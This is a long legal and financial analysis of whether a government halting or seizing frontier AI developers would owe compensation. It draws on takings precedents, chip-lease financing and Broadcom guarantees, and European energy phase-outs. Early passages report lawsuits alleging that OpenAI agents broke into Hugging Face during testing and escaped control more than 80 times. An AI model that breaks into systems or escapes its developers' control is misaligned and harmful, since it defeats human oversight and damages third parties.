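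Bot Mutiny's blog post *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful, including developing superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs say the companies know that "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. Much of the plaintiffs' evidence about future danger comes from statements by the companies' executives.

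If the nonprofits won on all of this, a later federal halt would arguably take nothing from the defendants, because California law would already have forbidden the work. The defendants would have lost their investments because of a court's reading of existing law, and the Takings Clause does not normally require compensation for that. The case therefore matters to lenders, even though the nonprofits seek no money from them and it involves no federal order.

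A complete victory seems unlikely. Courts in nuisance cases generally weigh the harm an activity causes against its usefulness, and these companies serve hospitals, businesses and a large part of the public. Predictions of catastrophe, even by chief executives, are also harder to prove than pollution from a factory. A judge might well conclude that Congress should decide whether a whole industry may continue.

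California's own lawsuit is narrower and therefore more promising. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, concerns the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

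A ruling for the state would establish that testing such models without proper containment was unlawful. The federal government could then refuse compensation for stopping that kind of testing. It could not rely on the same ruling to stop a developer that tested its models safely, or to ban the sale of a model that had caused no harm. Florida has made a similarly limited request, asking a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, and no court had ruled in either California case.

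The government would also struggle to use this defence if it banned Fable 5 after letting it return to sale in July, because it would have to argue that selling the model had never been lawful. Officials would have to show that they had since learned of a danger they could not have known about in July, and even that would better support a new regulation than a claim that sales had always been illegal.

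### How strong a claim would be

A developer would very probably lose a claim over a suspension of 135 days or less. *Tahoe-Sierra* and *Central Eureka* both favour the government, and the developer would still own its models afterwards. A permanent ban on one model would probably not require compensation either if the developer could keep selling others.

If the government permanently ended a solvent developer's whole AI business, the developer would have a serious claim for compensation, but it would still be more likely to lose than win. The loss could be close to total, and no precedent involves a lawful, unlicensed American industry of this size in peacetime. But the developer would have to persuade a court to give little weight to *Allied-General*, to the remark about personal property in *Lucas*, and to its own executives' years of public warnings.

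Musser's article does not change this estimate much, because it concerns rules that force companies to disclose secrets. Musser argues that the Takings Clause could be a significant barrier to such rules, and suggests that regulators consider performance standards, which can work without disclosure. If a halt order also made the developer publish how the model worked, that disclosure could be a taking even if the halt was not.

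Other facts could change the developer's odds more. A written federal promise that it could keep operating would help it most. Its case would also be stronger if officials renewed the suspension repeatedly until the model's commercial life had passed, or if evidence showed that they had stopped one company and left equally dangerous rivals alone. The government's case would be stronger if the developer had accepted a licence that allowed a halt, if its models had already caused serious harm, or if a court had found its methods to be a nuisance before the order. In a war, the government might win on *Central Eureka* alone.

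In most of these cases, creditors would depend on the company's claim for compensation. The halt affects the developer's property, so when a bondholder goes unpaid, the government usually hasn't taken anything the bondholder owned. If the developer entered Chapter 7, the trustee could pursue the takings claim on the creditors' behalf. A $100 billion claim with a one-in-five chance of success would have an expected value of $20 billion before legal costs, but a lender owed interest next month could not use the claim to pay its own bills.

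## When government takes possession of the company or its assets

A developer is considerably more likely to be compensated if officials take its property than if they forbid the developer to use it. When the government takes possession of property, courts usually require it to pay without weighing the size of the loss or the owner's expectations, two factors they would consider under the *Penn Central* test. Two groups of mine owners got opposite results during the Second World War because of this distinction.

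### Coal mines and gold mines

In May 1943, under threat of a national coal strike, the President ordered the Secretary of the Interior to take over any mine where miners had stopped work or might do so. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1951 decision in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.*, mine officials had to agree to act as the government's agents, and every mine had to fly the American flag and display placards reading "United States Property!" The government kept control of Pewee's mine until October 12.

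All nine justices agreed that the government's seizure of Pewee's coal mine was a taking. The owners of the gold mines closed in 1942 received nothing, because the government had never occupied their mines. Those owners lost all their production, whereas Pewee's mine was supposed to keep producing coal, so the severity of the loss does not explain the different outcomes.

The justices disagreed about what Pewee should receive. Its mine lost $36,128.96 while the government held it. The Court of Claims had awarded only $2,241.26, mostly for wage increases that the government had accepted, and Pewee did not appeal for more. Four justices thought that a government running a business should bear all its losses, like any other proprietor, even if the owner would have lost more. Justice Reed, who cast the deciding vote to uphold the award, thought the government should pay only for losses it had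 caused. The other four would have awarded nothing, because Pewee had not shown that the seizure cost it anything.

This disagreement could matter a lot to an AI developer that spends more than it earns. If officials ran one for five months and lost $10 billion, when its own managers would have lost $8 billion, the government would owe $10 billion under the first approach and $2 billion under Reed's. Reed's approach is probably the safer guide, since the other had only four votes.

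If officials enforced a halt order by changing the locks, taking over the administrator accounts and giving instructions to staff, the developer could argue that its case was like Pewee's rather than the gold mine owners', even though the officials only wanted the models switched off.

### Chips and buildings

The leading modern case on movable property is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal scheme to stabilise raisin prices required growers to hand over 47 per cent of their crop one year and 30 per cent the next. A government committee then owned those raisins, could sell them or give them away, and paid growers any profit left after its expenses. The Horne family refused to hand over their raisins, and the government fined them the value of the raisins plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

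The Court held that the government has the same duty to pay when it takes a car as when it takes a house. It accepted that a limit on raisin production might have cost growers just as much without being an automatic taking, but said that the Constitution "is concerned with means as well as ends". The growers' right to leftover profits did not remove the government's duty to pay, because that right depended on the committee's decisions and had been worth nothing in one of the two years. If officials seized a developer's chips, they could not avoid paying for them by promising to return whatever remained after a sale.

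The payment would go to whoever owned the chips, which might be a leasing company or a special-purpose vehicle. A lender with a lien could also have its own claim. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the government took over unfinished boats from a defaulting boatbuilder, which left the builder's suppliers unable to enforce their liens. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the liens. A secured lender is therefore better off after a seizure than after a ban, when it would usually have to rely on the developer's claim.

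Data centres have at least as much protection as chips. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a New York law requiring a landlord to accept cable television equipment on her roof was a taking. The government would therefore owe some compensation for permanently occupying a single hall of a data centre, even if the developer kept the rest.

Some exceptions to the compensation requirement would help a government that seized a dangerous model. Harvard Law School's *Takings clause applies to physical seizure of personal property* (2015) notes that a state can still ban making or possessing dangerous things such as heroin. If Congress banned possession of a model, officials collecting the weights could say they were only enforcing the ban. In *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit denied compensation to an innocent wholesaler whose medicines had expired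 while prosecutors held them as evidence. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied compensation for oil facilities in Manila that the US Army had destroyed to keep them from the advancing Japanese.

The government could rely on *Caltex* if it deleted weights to stop an imminent theft or prevent a model from spreading. Its case would be much weaker if it kept the weights and ran the model for its own purposes.

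### Model weights and trade secrets

The government can copy a model's weights and leave the original with the developer, which could keep selling access. *Horne* quotes an 1882 patent case in which the Supreme Court said the government cannot use a patented invention without paying. A developer could argue that the same principle covers secret weights. Its loss might be modest if the government kept the copy confidential, perhaps the fee the developer would have charged the government. Publishing the weights would destroy the secret, and the developer could lose most of the model's value.

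Taking every copy would look more like taking the raisins in *Horne*, but the precedents on secrets mostly concern disclosure. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, trade secrets are protected as property, but the government can require a company to reveal one in exchange for permission to sell its product. In *Horne*, the government argued that growers had similarly accepted its terms by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that Monsanto had received a licence to sell dangerous chemicals, whereas raisins are "a healthy snack" and selling them is not a special government benefit.

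Congress might one day require developers to hand over a model's weights as a condition of selling it. Courts would then have to decide whether the model was more like the pesticides in Monsanto or the raisins in Horne. A model that can break into computer systems seems closer to a pesticide. But Monsanto had to submit information about the safety of its products, so that precedent would fit a requirement to submit safety tests well. Demanding the weights for the government's own use would be closer to demanding part of the raisin crop.

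Elon Musk's company xAI is testing how far *Monsanto* protects AI developers by challenging AB 2013, a California law that took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). It covers models released since 2022 and does not require developers to disclose model weights.

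xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets, either automatically or under the *Penn Central* test. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts both arguments and knows of no company that has won an automatic takings claim over trade secrets. Publishing a secret destroys it instead of transferring it to the government, so the precedents on physical seizures fit awkwardly. Hattingh also doubts that a general summary would reveal anything valuable, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already published theirs. xAI's best point is that the law applies to older models. A company can decide whether to release a new model under known rules, but it cannot go back and withhold one it released in 2022.

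In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He thought the takings claim unlikely to succeed "as pled", though he accepted that details of datasets could in theory be trade secrets (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). xAI had described the industry in general terms without alleging that its own data was unique or its cleaning methods distinctive (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the judges appeared sceptical of its challenge at a hearing on November 18 (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026).

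xAI's difficulties say little about a seizure of weights. A developer would have no trouble identifying a file that officials had copied or removed, or showing that it had kept the file secret.

### Company stock

The government could also take control of a developer by acquiring its shares. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, explain that the government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it considered harmful. It could presumably use those powers to stop a training run without issuing a halt order.

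Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's books, art, journalism, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He says the public should share in the wealth because everyone contributed, and should have a say in how companies use the technology.

Law professor Ilya Somin replies in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that stock is private property, and that taking half of it is as much a taking as seizing half a house. He thinks calling the plan a tax makes no difference, because by that reasoning the government could take someone's home as a tax payable in land. Somin also objects that almost all work builds on earlier knowledge. He says that if companies used creative work illegally, the people who made it should sue for damages, whereas the plan would give them nothing and enrich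 the government.

Somin is probably right about a law that demands voting shares and nothing else. But courts very rarely treat taxes as takings, so a company would find it harder to challenge a tax payable in cash or stock. Such a tax might face other objections, because the Constitution restricts direct federal taxes on property. Paying for the shares would solve the takings problem but defeat much of Sanders's purpose. Buying half of the invented developer's $185 billion in shares would cost the public $92.5 billion.

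President Trump has suggested that AI companies might give the public a stake voluntarily. Somin considers this less obviously unconstitutional but has other legal objections. Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that such a deal would be voluntary, because the companies depend on the government for contracts and regulatory approvals.

### What happened to AIG's shareholders

The courts have already considered a government stake that a company's board agreed to under pressure. In September 2008, the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which was about to run out of cash. The loan terms required AIG to hand over shares amounting to almost 80 per cent of the company. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive, later sued the United States.

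In *Starr International v. United States* (2015), the Court of Federal Claims held that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the shares. It called this an illegal exaction, meaning the government took something without authority. But it awarded no damages, reasoning that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and left its shareholders with nothing.

In 2017 the Federal Circuit set aside the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct. It held that any claim over the new shares belonged to AIG, not to Starr, because the harm to shareholders came from harm to the company. AIG's board had already declined to sue.

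A court would find it hard to award no damages again if the AI developer were solvent, because its shareholders would have owned something valuable without the government's intervention. The ruling on who may sue is a bigger problem for them. If the Sanders tax made a company issue new shares to the government, existing shareholders would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company. Under the reasoning in *Starr*, the company might have to bring the claim, and the government would by then have half the votes and seats on the board. Shareholders could more easily challenge a law that took their existing shares directly.

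### Why owners of seized banks were not paid

The government often takes over whole banks, and their owners have generally failed to win compensation. Saratoga, a California savings and loan association, began operating in 1983 with federal deposit insurance. In November 1989, a federal agency took possession of its offices, and in June 1990 the agency liquidated most of its business. Saratoga's owner sued, alleging a physical taking.

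Saratoga's owner lost in the Federal Circuit's *California Housing Securities, Inc. v. United States* (1992). The court accepted that the right to exclude others is among the most valuable parts of owning property, but held that Saratoga had never had this right against bank regulators. Saratoga had chosen to enter a closely regulated business and had accepted deposit insurance, and the law already allowed officials to seize an institution that had lost a substantial part of its assets through unsafe practices. Saratoga could have expected a chance to challenge the seizure in court, but not payment for it.

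The owner had relied on *Pewee Coal*. The Federal Circuit replied that the scheme for seizing coal mines "appeared suddenly", after Pewee had gone into business, so Pewee could reasonably expect to keep its mine or be paid for it.

The Federal Circuit's *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994) applied the same reasoning to a national bank in New York. The bank had sold certificates that it treated as investments. Regulators considered them deposits, and counting them that way would have made the bank insolvent. News of the investigation caused a run, and the regulator closed the bank. Its main shareholder argued that the bank had been solvent and that officials had tolerated the same certificates four years earlier. The court said that past tolerance could not prevent the regulator from correcting a mistake. A mistaken closure might violate due process, but it would not be a taking,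 and the Due Process Clause does not itself require the government to pay money.

Shareholders of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also lost in court after the government took over both companies in 2008. The Federal Circuit upheld the dismissal of their claims in *Washington Federal v. United States*, according to the property-law blog post *CAFED Fed Takeover of Fannie Mae Freddie Mac Not an Exaction* (2022). Neither company took insured deposits, but both had federal charters and a federal regulator.

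### A developer with no charter or deposit insurance

The reasoning in the bank cases does not readily extend to today's AI developers. They have no federal charter and receive nothing comparable to deposit insurance. They were built when no statute let a federal agency take possession of a developer that became unsafe. If Congress passed such a statute tomorrow and officials used it the next week, the seized developer's position would be much closer to Pewee's than to Saratoga's.

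Export controls and public warnings would weaken a developer's claim over a ban, but they gave investors no notice that officials might occupy the company. The FRONTIER Act would not give that notice either, because it would let the Secretary suspend a model but not take over its developer.

Officials would still need legal authority for a seizure. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power. Under *Golden Pacific*, a takings claim also requires that the government acted with authority. A developer seized without that authority would probably ask a court to return the company, or might claim an illegal exaction, as Starr did.

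### Whether a licensing law would change the answer

Congress could create a licence for training frontier models and provide that a receiver may take over a licensed company that loses control of a model. Companies founded after the law passed, and their investors, would know the terms. If officials appointed a receiver on a ground stated in the law, the bank cases would give the government a strong defence against claims for compensation.

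The defence would be weaker if Congress wrote the grounds too broadly. Under *Horne*, the government cannot treat ordinary commerce as a favour for which owners must give up their right to compensation. A licence that let officials take the company at any time, for any reason and without payment would be hard to defend as a safety rule. Banks also receive deposit insurance, whereas an AI licence would mostly let developers do what they had previously done without one. Congress could strengthen the government's position by offering developers something in return, such as a limit on liability for accidents.

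The answer is less clear for companies that already exist. In *California Housing*, the court said that businesses in a regulated field must expect later amendments, so the government might argue that a power to seize developers was a foreseeable addition to a power to suspend their models. But the changes affecting Saratoga were mainly procedural, because officials could already have seized it in 1983. Giving the government power to seize AI companies for the first time would be a much larger change.

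A court might distinguish models trained before the licensing law from those trained under it. Any advantage for the older models would be brief. If a model's earnings halve every six to 12 months, between 6 and 25 per cent of them would remain after two years, and by then nearly all of a successful developer's value would come from licensed models.

The date a shareholder bought its shares would probably matter less. If the government seizes the company's assets, the claim usually belongs to the company, so a court would mainly consider what the company knew when it invested. The Supreme Court also held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001) that acquiring land after a restriction took effect did not automatically bar the landowner's claim.

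### How much the government must pay

The government must normally pay market value, which is the price a willing buyer would give a willing seller at the time of the taking. The Hornes' raisins were easy to value because the government had already fined the family $483,843.53 for them. Courts base compensation on what the owner has lost, not what the government has gained. If a model were worth $150 billion on the market and $500 billion to the armed forces, the government would owe $150 billion.

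In *Horne*, the government also wanted credit for the benefits that growers received from its regulation of the market, such as stronger demand for raisins, but the Court refused. That ruling would make it hard for the government to reduce an AI developer's award on the ground that public research or humanity's collective knowledge had helped create the company.

A willing seller need not accept a liquidation price. The hypothetical developer's equipment was worth $20 billion to the working business and $12 billion in a liquidation, and its market value would probably lie between those figures. The constitutional measure of compensation is therefore closer to baseline A, the company without a halt, than to OLA's liquidation value, but it excludes some losses that baseline A includes.

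The most important exclusion is lost profits. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took farmland from a family that grew and canned a special kind of corn. The Supreme Court allowed payment for the land but not for the business, which the family could not re-establish elsewhere. If the government took a developer's data centre, it would similarly owe the value of the building, including what a buyer would pay for its location and power supply, but not the sales the developer lost while looking for another.

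When the government seizes property temporarily, it usually owes the owner the reasonable value of the property's use. Suppose a data centre would rent for $200 million a month and the government keeps it for five months. The government would owe about $1 billion, even if the developer could have earned $4 billion by using the centre itself.

The government may owe more if it takes over the business as well as the building. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over a laundry for several years to wash soldiers' clothes. The Supreme Court held that rent for the premises was not enough, because the owner's relationships with its customers might also have lost value while it could not serve them. A developer could make the same argument if officials ran its models for government agencies and its commercial customers moved to a rival. The developer would still have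 to prove what a buyer would have paid for those relationships.

The valuation date could matter even more than these exclusions. If officials banned a model on Monday and seized it on Tuesday, they could argue that the weights were worth nothing when seized because no one could lawfully buy them. The owner would reply that the ban and the seizure were parts of one taking, so the court should use the weights' value before the ban. When the government buys land for a project, federal appraisers ordinarily ignore price changes caused by that project. *Horne* also cites a case that excluded price rises based on speculation about what the government would have to pay. These rules favour the owner's argument, but they come from cases in which the government wanted the property for a project. If officials could show that the ban was a separate and lawful safety measure, a court might accept the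 lower value.

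## Stranded chips and data centres

A halt order usually leaves chips and buildings in place and free for others to use, so their owners' losses depend on whether anyone else wants them. In some of the largest recent deals, the AI developer leases its chips, so a halt could pass losses on to banks, insurers and the chipmaker.

### From the lenders to the chips

In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged to finance a special-purpose vehicle that buys tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designs with the chipmaker Broadcom. The vehicle leases the chips to Anthropic and repays its lenders from the rent. According to CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up*, the chips go into sites run by Fluidstack, a cloud company.

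On June 4, while the deal was still being sold to investors, Smalera (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1* that the reported total was about $36 billion. Apollo (2026) announced a $35 billion financing on June 9, and The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*, which relays the Financial Times, describes that deal as final. The lenders committed the money in June but pay it out over several years.

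Anthropic's prospectus lists five-year equipment leases of this kind with Broadcom, with rent of about $161.2 billion before interest, and some of the capacity came online this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That rent covers much more equipment than the June vehicle could buy.

The vehicle raised its money in four layers. The most detailed account is by 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting.

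| Layer | Amount ($bn) | Interest | Main buyers | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | 6 | 1 point above US Treasuries | Banks | Yes |
| A2 notes | 24 | 5.75% | Insurers and other institutions | Yes |
| B notes | 4.5 | 8.5% | Other investors | No |
| Equity | 0.8 | None fixed | Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo | No |

If Anthropic misses its rent for long enough, the vehicle sells the chips to repay the notes. If the sale raises too little, Broadcom makes up the whole shortfall for the A1 and A2 holders. This promise, called residual value support, protects lenders against a low resale price. The Paypers describes a narrower promise to cover missed interest payments, but Bloomberg's broader version is closer to what Broadcom has since told regulators about a second, similar deal.

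B noteholders receive 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2 noteholders, or about $124 million a year on $4.5 billion, largely because they have no promise from Broadcom. They are therefore already receiving some compensation for the risk that Anthropic stops paying, whatever the reason.

### Who loses first if Anthropic is halted

A halt would not immediately cost the lenders anything. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic cannot leave the Broadcom leases except on default, so it would presumably owe rent on chips it was forbidden to use. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, a summary of a Fortune article. Rent on the Broadcom leases would average about $32 billion a year once all the equipment had arrived. Anthropic could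 pay that for some time if it had no other bills, but it also has very large cloud commitments.

Anthropic can also postpone part of the cost. Under a March 2026 agreement, it may cover eligible rent by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to Broadcom. The interest compounds instead of falling due in cash (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The rate is normally 9 per cent but rises to 13 per cent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which a long halt would make more likely. If Anthropic covered $10 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for three years, it would owe about $13 billion at the lower rate and about $14.4 billion at the higher one.

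Broadcom would therefore start bearing the cost of a halt before any default. If Anthropic later went into Chapter 7, Broadcom would be one of its creditors and could also owe money to the vehicle's lenders.

Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle has spent all its money and repaid none of its debt. Leaving aside interest, sale costs and anything the vehicle recovers from Anthropic, the losses depend on what the chips fetch:

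| Chips fetch ($bn) | Vehicle's owner loses | B noteholders lose | Broadcom pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 21 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 23 |

The A1 and A2 holders lose nothing in any row if Broadcom can pay. Broadcom has put its maximum exposure at $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of senior notes.

A compensation rule that paid only the halted developer would leave out most of these people. The chips belong to the vehicle, and most of the loss in the last row would fall on Broadcom. Congress would have to specify whether Broadcom could claim compensation for what it had paid the lenders. Otherwise, the government might pay lenders for a loss that Broadcom had already covered.

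### A halt at one firm and a halt everywhere

The order would probably not bar other companies from using the chips. An order under the FRONTIER Act applies to a model and others closely related to it, and the same chips can run different models. If officials stopped only Anthropic, its chips would come onto a market where they have recently been very scarce. Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeded its computing capacity, and that it paid more per unit for extra capacity at short notice.

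TPUs may still be hard to sell or re-lease. UA.News reported that Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said they carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Software written for Nvidia's chips often needs substantial changes to run well on TPUs. Google already uses TPUs on a huge scale and is the obvious buyer, but the lack of other obvious buyers would weaken the seller's bargaining position. The racks are also installed in particular buildings with their own power and cooling, so a new user would have to rent space there or pay to move them.

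The terms of Broadcom's second deal provide a formula for calculating how much the resale price matters. In October 2026, three banks and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion to another vehicle that will lease Broadcom equipment to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. According to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026), its support equals the first-lien debt, which has the first claim on the equipment. That debt is about $43.5 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

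If Anthropic defaults and the racks fetch less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding lease amount, Broadcom will pay the difference. Its maximum liability is about $43 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Broadcom Stock Tumbles 7% as Redburn Downgrade Flags $43 Billion AI Backstop*, which quotes the company's filing. That implies a lease balance of about $59 billion at its peak. Broadcom expects its exposure to fall to zero over five years of rent payments, and a chart in its investor presentation shows a straight-line decline, according to TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Broadcom, 63 miliardi per Anthropic*.

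Suppose a vehicle buys chips for 100 and the lease balance falls evenly over five years. The chips lose 30 per cent of their remaining value each year. They sell at this normal second-hand price if the halt affects one firm, but for a third of it if the halt is industry-wide. The 30 per cent and one-third figures are invented. "Junior investors" here means the second-lien lenders and the vehicle's owner.

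| Years of rent paid | Lease balance | One firm: chips fetch | Broadcom pays | Junior investors lose | All firms: chips fetch | Broadcom pays | Junior investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 39 | 28 |
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 0 | 10 | 23 | 35 | 22 |
| 2 | 60 | 49 | 0 | 11 | 16 | 27 | 17 |
| 3 | 40 | 34 | 0 | 6 | 11 | 18 | 11 |

If only one firm stops, the junior investors lose some money and Broadcom pays nothing. Broadcom bears the largest loss if every firm stops. The total loss in that case is greatest when the chips are new, so a halt ordered just after delivery would cost far more than one ordered three years later.

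An industry-wide halt also removes the most likely buyers. Google would have spare TPUs if it had to stop developing frontier models, though it could use some for search and advertising. Drug companies, weather forecasters and universities would take some capacity at a low enough price, but they would replace little of the demand from companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year. Export controls would reduce sales to the foreign developers most likely to want the chips.

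The effect would be smaller if the government banned training but let existing models keep serving customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at least 66 per cent of its computing budget on training, research and internal use, and at most 27 per cent on paying customers. If a training ban freed the whole 66 per cent and service to paying customers grew by half, a little over 50 per cent of the capacity would still be idle. That figure is probably too high, because some research and internal use would continue.

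### Whether Broadcom could pay

Broadcom told regulators that it was unlikely to have to pay, citing the profits it expects Anthropic to make and the lasting value of the equipment. An industry-wide halt would undermine both assumptions.

The two arrangements could cost Broadcom about $72 billion if the exposures are separate, which the company has not confirmed, according to IBTimes Australia. Broadcom had about $24 billion in cash in early August and generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow in a single quarter, so it might be able to pay over time if its business stayed healthy. But AI chips brought in about 56 per cent of its revenue that quarter, and a general halt would remove much of that income just as lenders asked for their money.

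Broadcom may give more guarantees. SiliconANGLE reports that its chief executive has said the company is considering them for two leading AI labs. IBTimes Australia mentions reports of more than $50 billion in financing for OpenAI's chips. Moody's, another ratings agency, warned that several such deals in a short time would increase the risk. If government orders halted both labs, Broadcom could face claims on all of these guarantees at once.

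Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, similarly told Fortune that supplier guarantees can protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. If Broadcom could not pay, losses would reach the A1 and A2 noteholders, including the banks and Apollo's insurance business, Athene. These lenders accepted a low return for what they were told was safe debt. They would be among the more sympathetic claimants for government compensation, and protecting them would also protect Broadcom.

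### How quickly chips lose value

There is little public evidence of resale prices for large numbers of TPUs, so valuers would have to rely on rents, accounting estimates and prices for other chips. Rents for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, fell from roughly $8 an hour at the height of the 2023 shortage to between $2 and $3 in 2025. Part of that fall came from new supply and newer chips rather than wear and tear.

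A more recent contract suggests that rents can stay high when capacity is scarce. Smalera reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. That comes to at most $7.80 per chip per hour. The price includes the building, power and exclusive use of a very large connected system, so it is not directly comparable with the rent for a single H100. A valuer who used the contract price for a liquidation would also have to assume that another customer wanted the whole site.

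Accounting estimates fall in a narrower range, but they are less direct evidence of resale value because they spread a cost over time and don't predict what a buyer would pay on a particular day. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that two to three years was more realistic for AI chips. The Paypers reports that lenders are still debating how fast these assets depreciate.

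The difference matters for Broadcom even if the government halts only one firm. If the chips in the table lost 50 per cent of their value a year instead of 30, Broadcom would owe 8 after one year of rent and 18.5 after two. TradingCenter.it points out that a chip can still work but lose its commercial value because a newer one does the same job more cheaply. A government would have good reason to exclude that part of the loss from compensation, since it would have happened without a halt.

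Data centre buildings and their power connections should last much longer than the chips and have more possible uses, though a building designed for dense AI racks may be far larger than an ordinary cloud customer needs. Lenders have also sought protection when financing data centres. Meta guaranteed the value of Hyperion, its Louisiana data centre, in an arrangement that 董 compares to Broadcom's. But Meta is also the site's tenant, so an order that damaged its business would make it less able both to pay rent and to honour the guarantee.

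### Germany's nuclear exit

Governments have closed other industries before their equipment wore out. In 2002, Germany banned new nuclear power stations and gave each existing one a fixed amount of electricity that it could still generate. Companies could transfer these allowances between plants. In late 2010, a new government granted large additional allowances, extending the plants' lives by about 12 years on average. It reversed this decision after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and a law passed that summer also set a closing date for every plant.

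E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the nuclear exit in the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on 6 December 2016 that the exit was not an expropriation because the state had not acquired the plants. The court also held that the government could withdraw the extra allowances of 2010 without compensation, since the companies had received them through a political decision rather than earned them by their own investment.

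The companies won on two narrower points. The first was that the fixed closing dates left RWE and Vattenfall unable to use a substantial part of their 2002 allowances within their own groups. The court considered these allowances specially protected because they were part of the original compromise over the exit. It required the legislature to provide some remedy, but not necessarily their full market value.

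Second, the court held that the companies were owed compensation for investments they had made in their plants because of the 2010 extension, if the reversal had made those investments worthless. This applied to investments made between 28 October 2010, when parliament approved the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the environment ministry ordered a pause after Fukushima. The companies had been entitled to rely on the extension during that period because parliament had encouraged the spending and they did not have to expect it to change course within the same parliamentary term.

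A first compensation law failed. In 2020 the court found that it had never come into force and would not have been adequate anyway. In March 2021, almost ten years after Fukushima, the government and the companies agreed on payments of about €2.4 billion:

| Company | For electricity it could no longer generate (€m) | For wasted investment (€m) | Total (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 |
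| RWE | 860 | 20 | 880 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285 | 142.5 | 2,427.5 |

In return, the companies dropped their legal claims, including Vattenfall's international arbitration case. EnBW was paid even though it had not joined the constitutional complaint.

Only 6 per cent of the compensation was for wasted investment. Nearly all the rest paid RWE and Vattenfall for a specific quantity of electricity that the 2002 law had allowed them to generate. No AI developer is in a comparable position at present, but one would be if Congress issued licences for a stated number of years or amount of computing and then cancelled them early.

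### The Dutch coal ban

A Dutch law passed in December 2019 banned burning coal to generate electricity, but allowed the newest plants to continue until the end of 2029. Two of these plants, RWE's at Eemshaven and Uniper's at Maasvlakte, had opened only in about 2015 and 2016. Their owners had chosen to build them in the 2000s, when the Dutch government welcomed new coal plants, and had expected them to run for decades.

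RWE and Uniper sued for compensation, and the District Court of The Hague rejected their claims on 30 November 2022. It accepted that the ban interfered with their property but considered it a restriction on use. The companies kept their plants and could burn other fuels, such as biomass. They objected that conversion would be unprofitable without subsidies. This is a serious argument, because being allowed to run a plant at a loss does not preserve much of its value.

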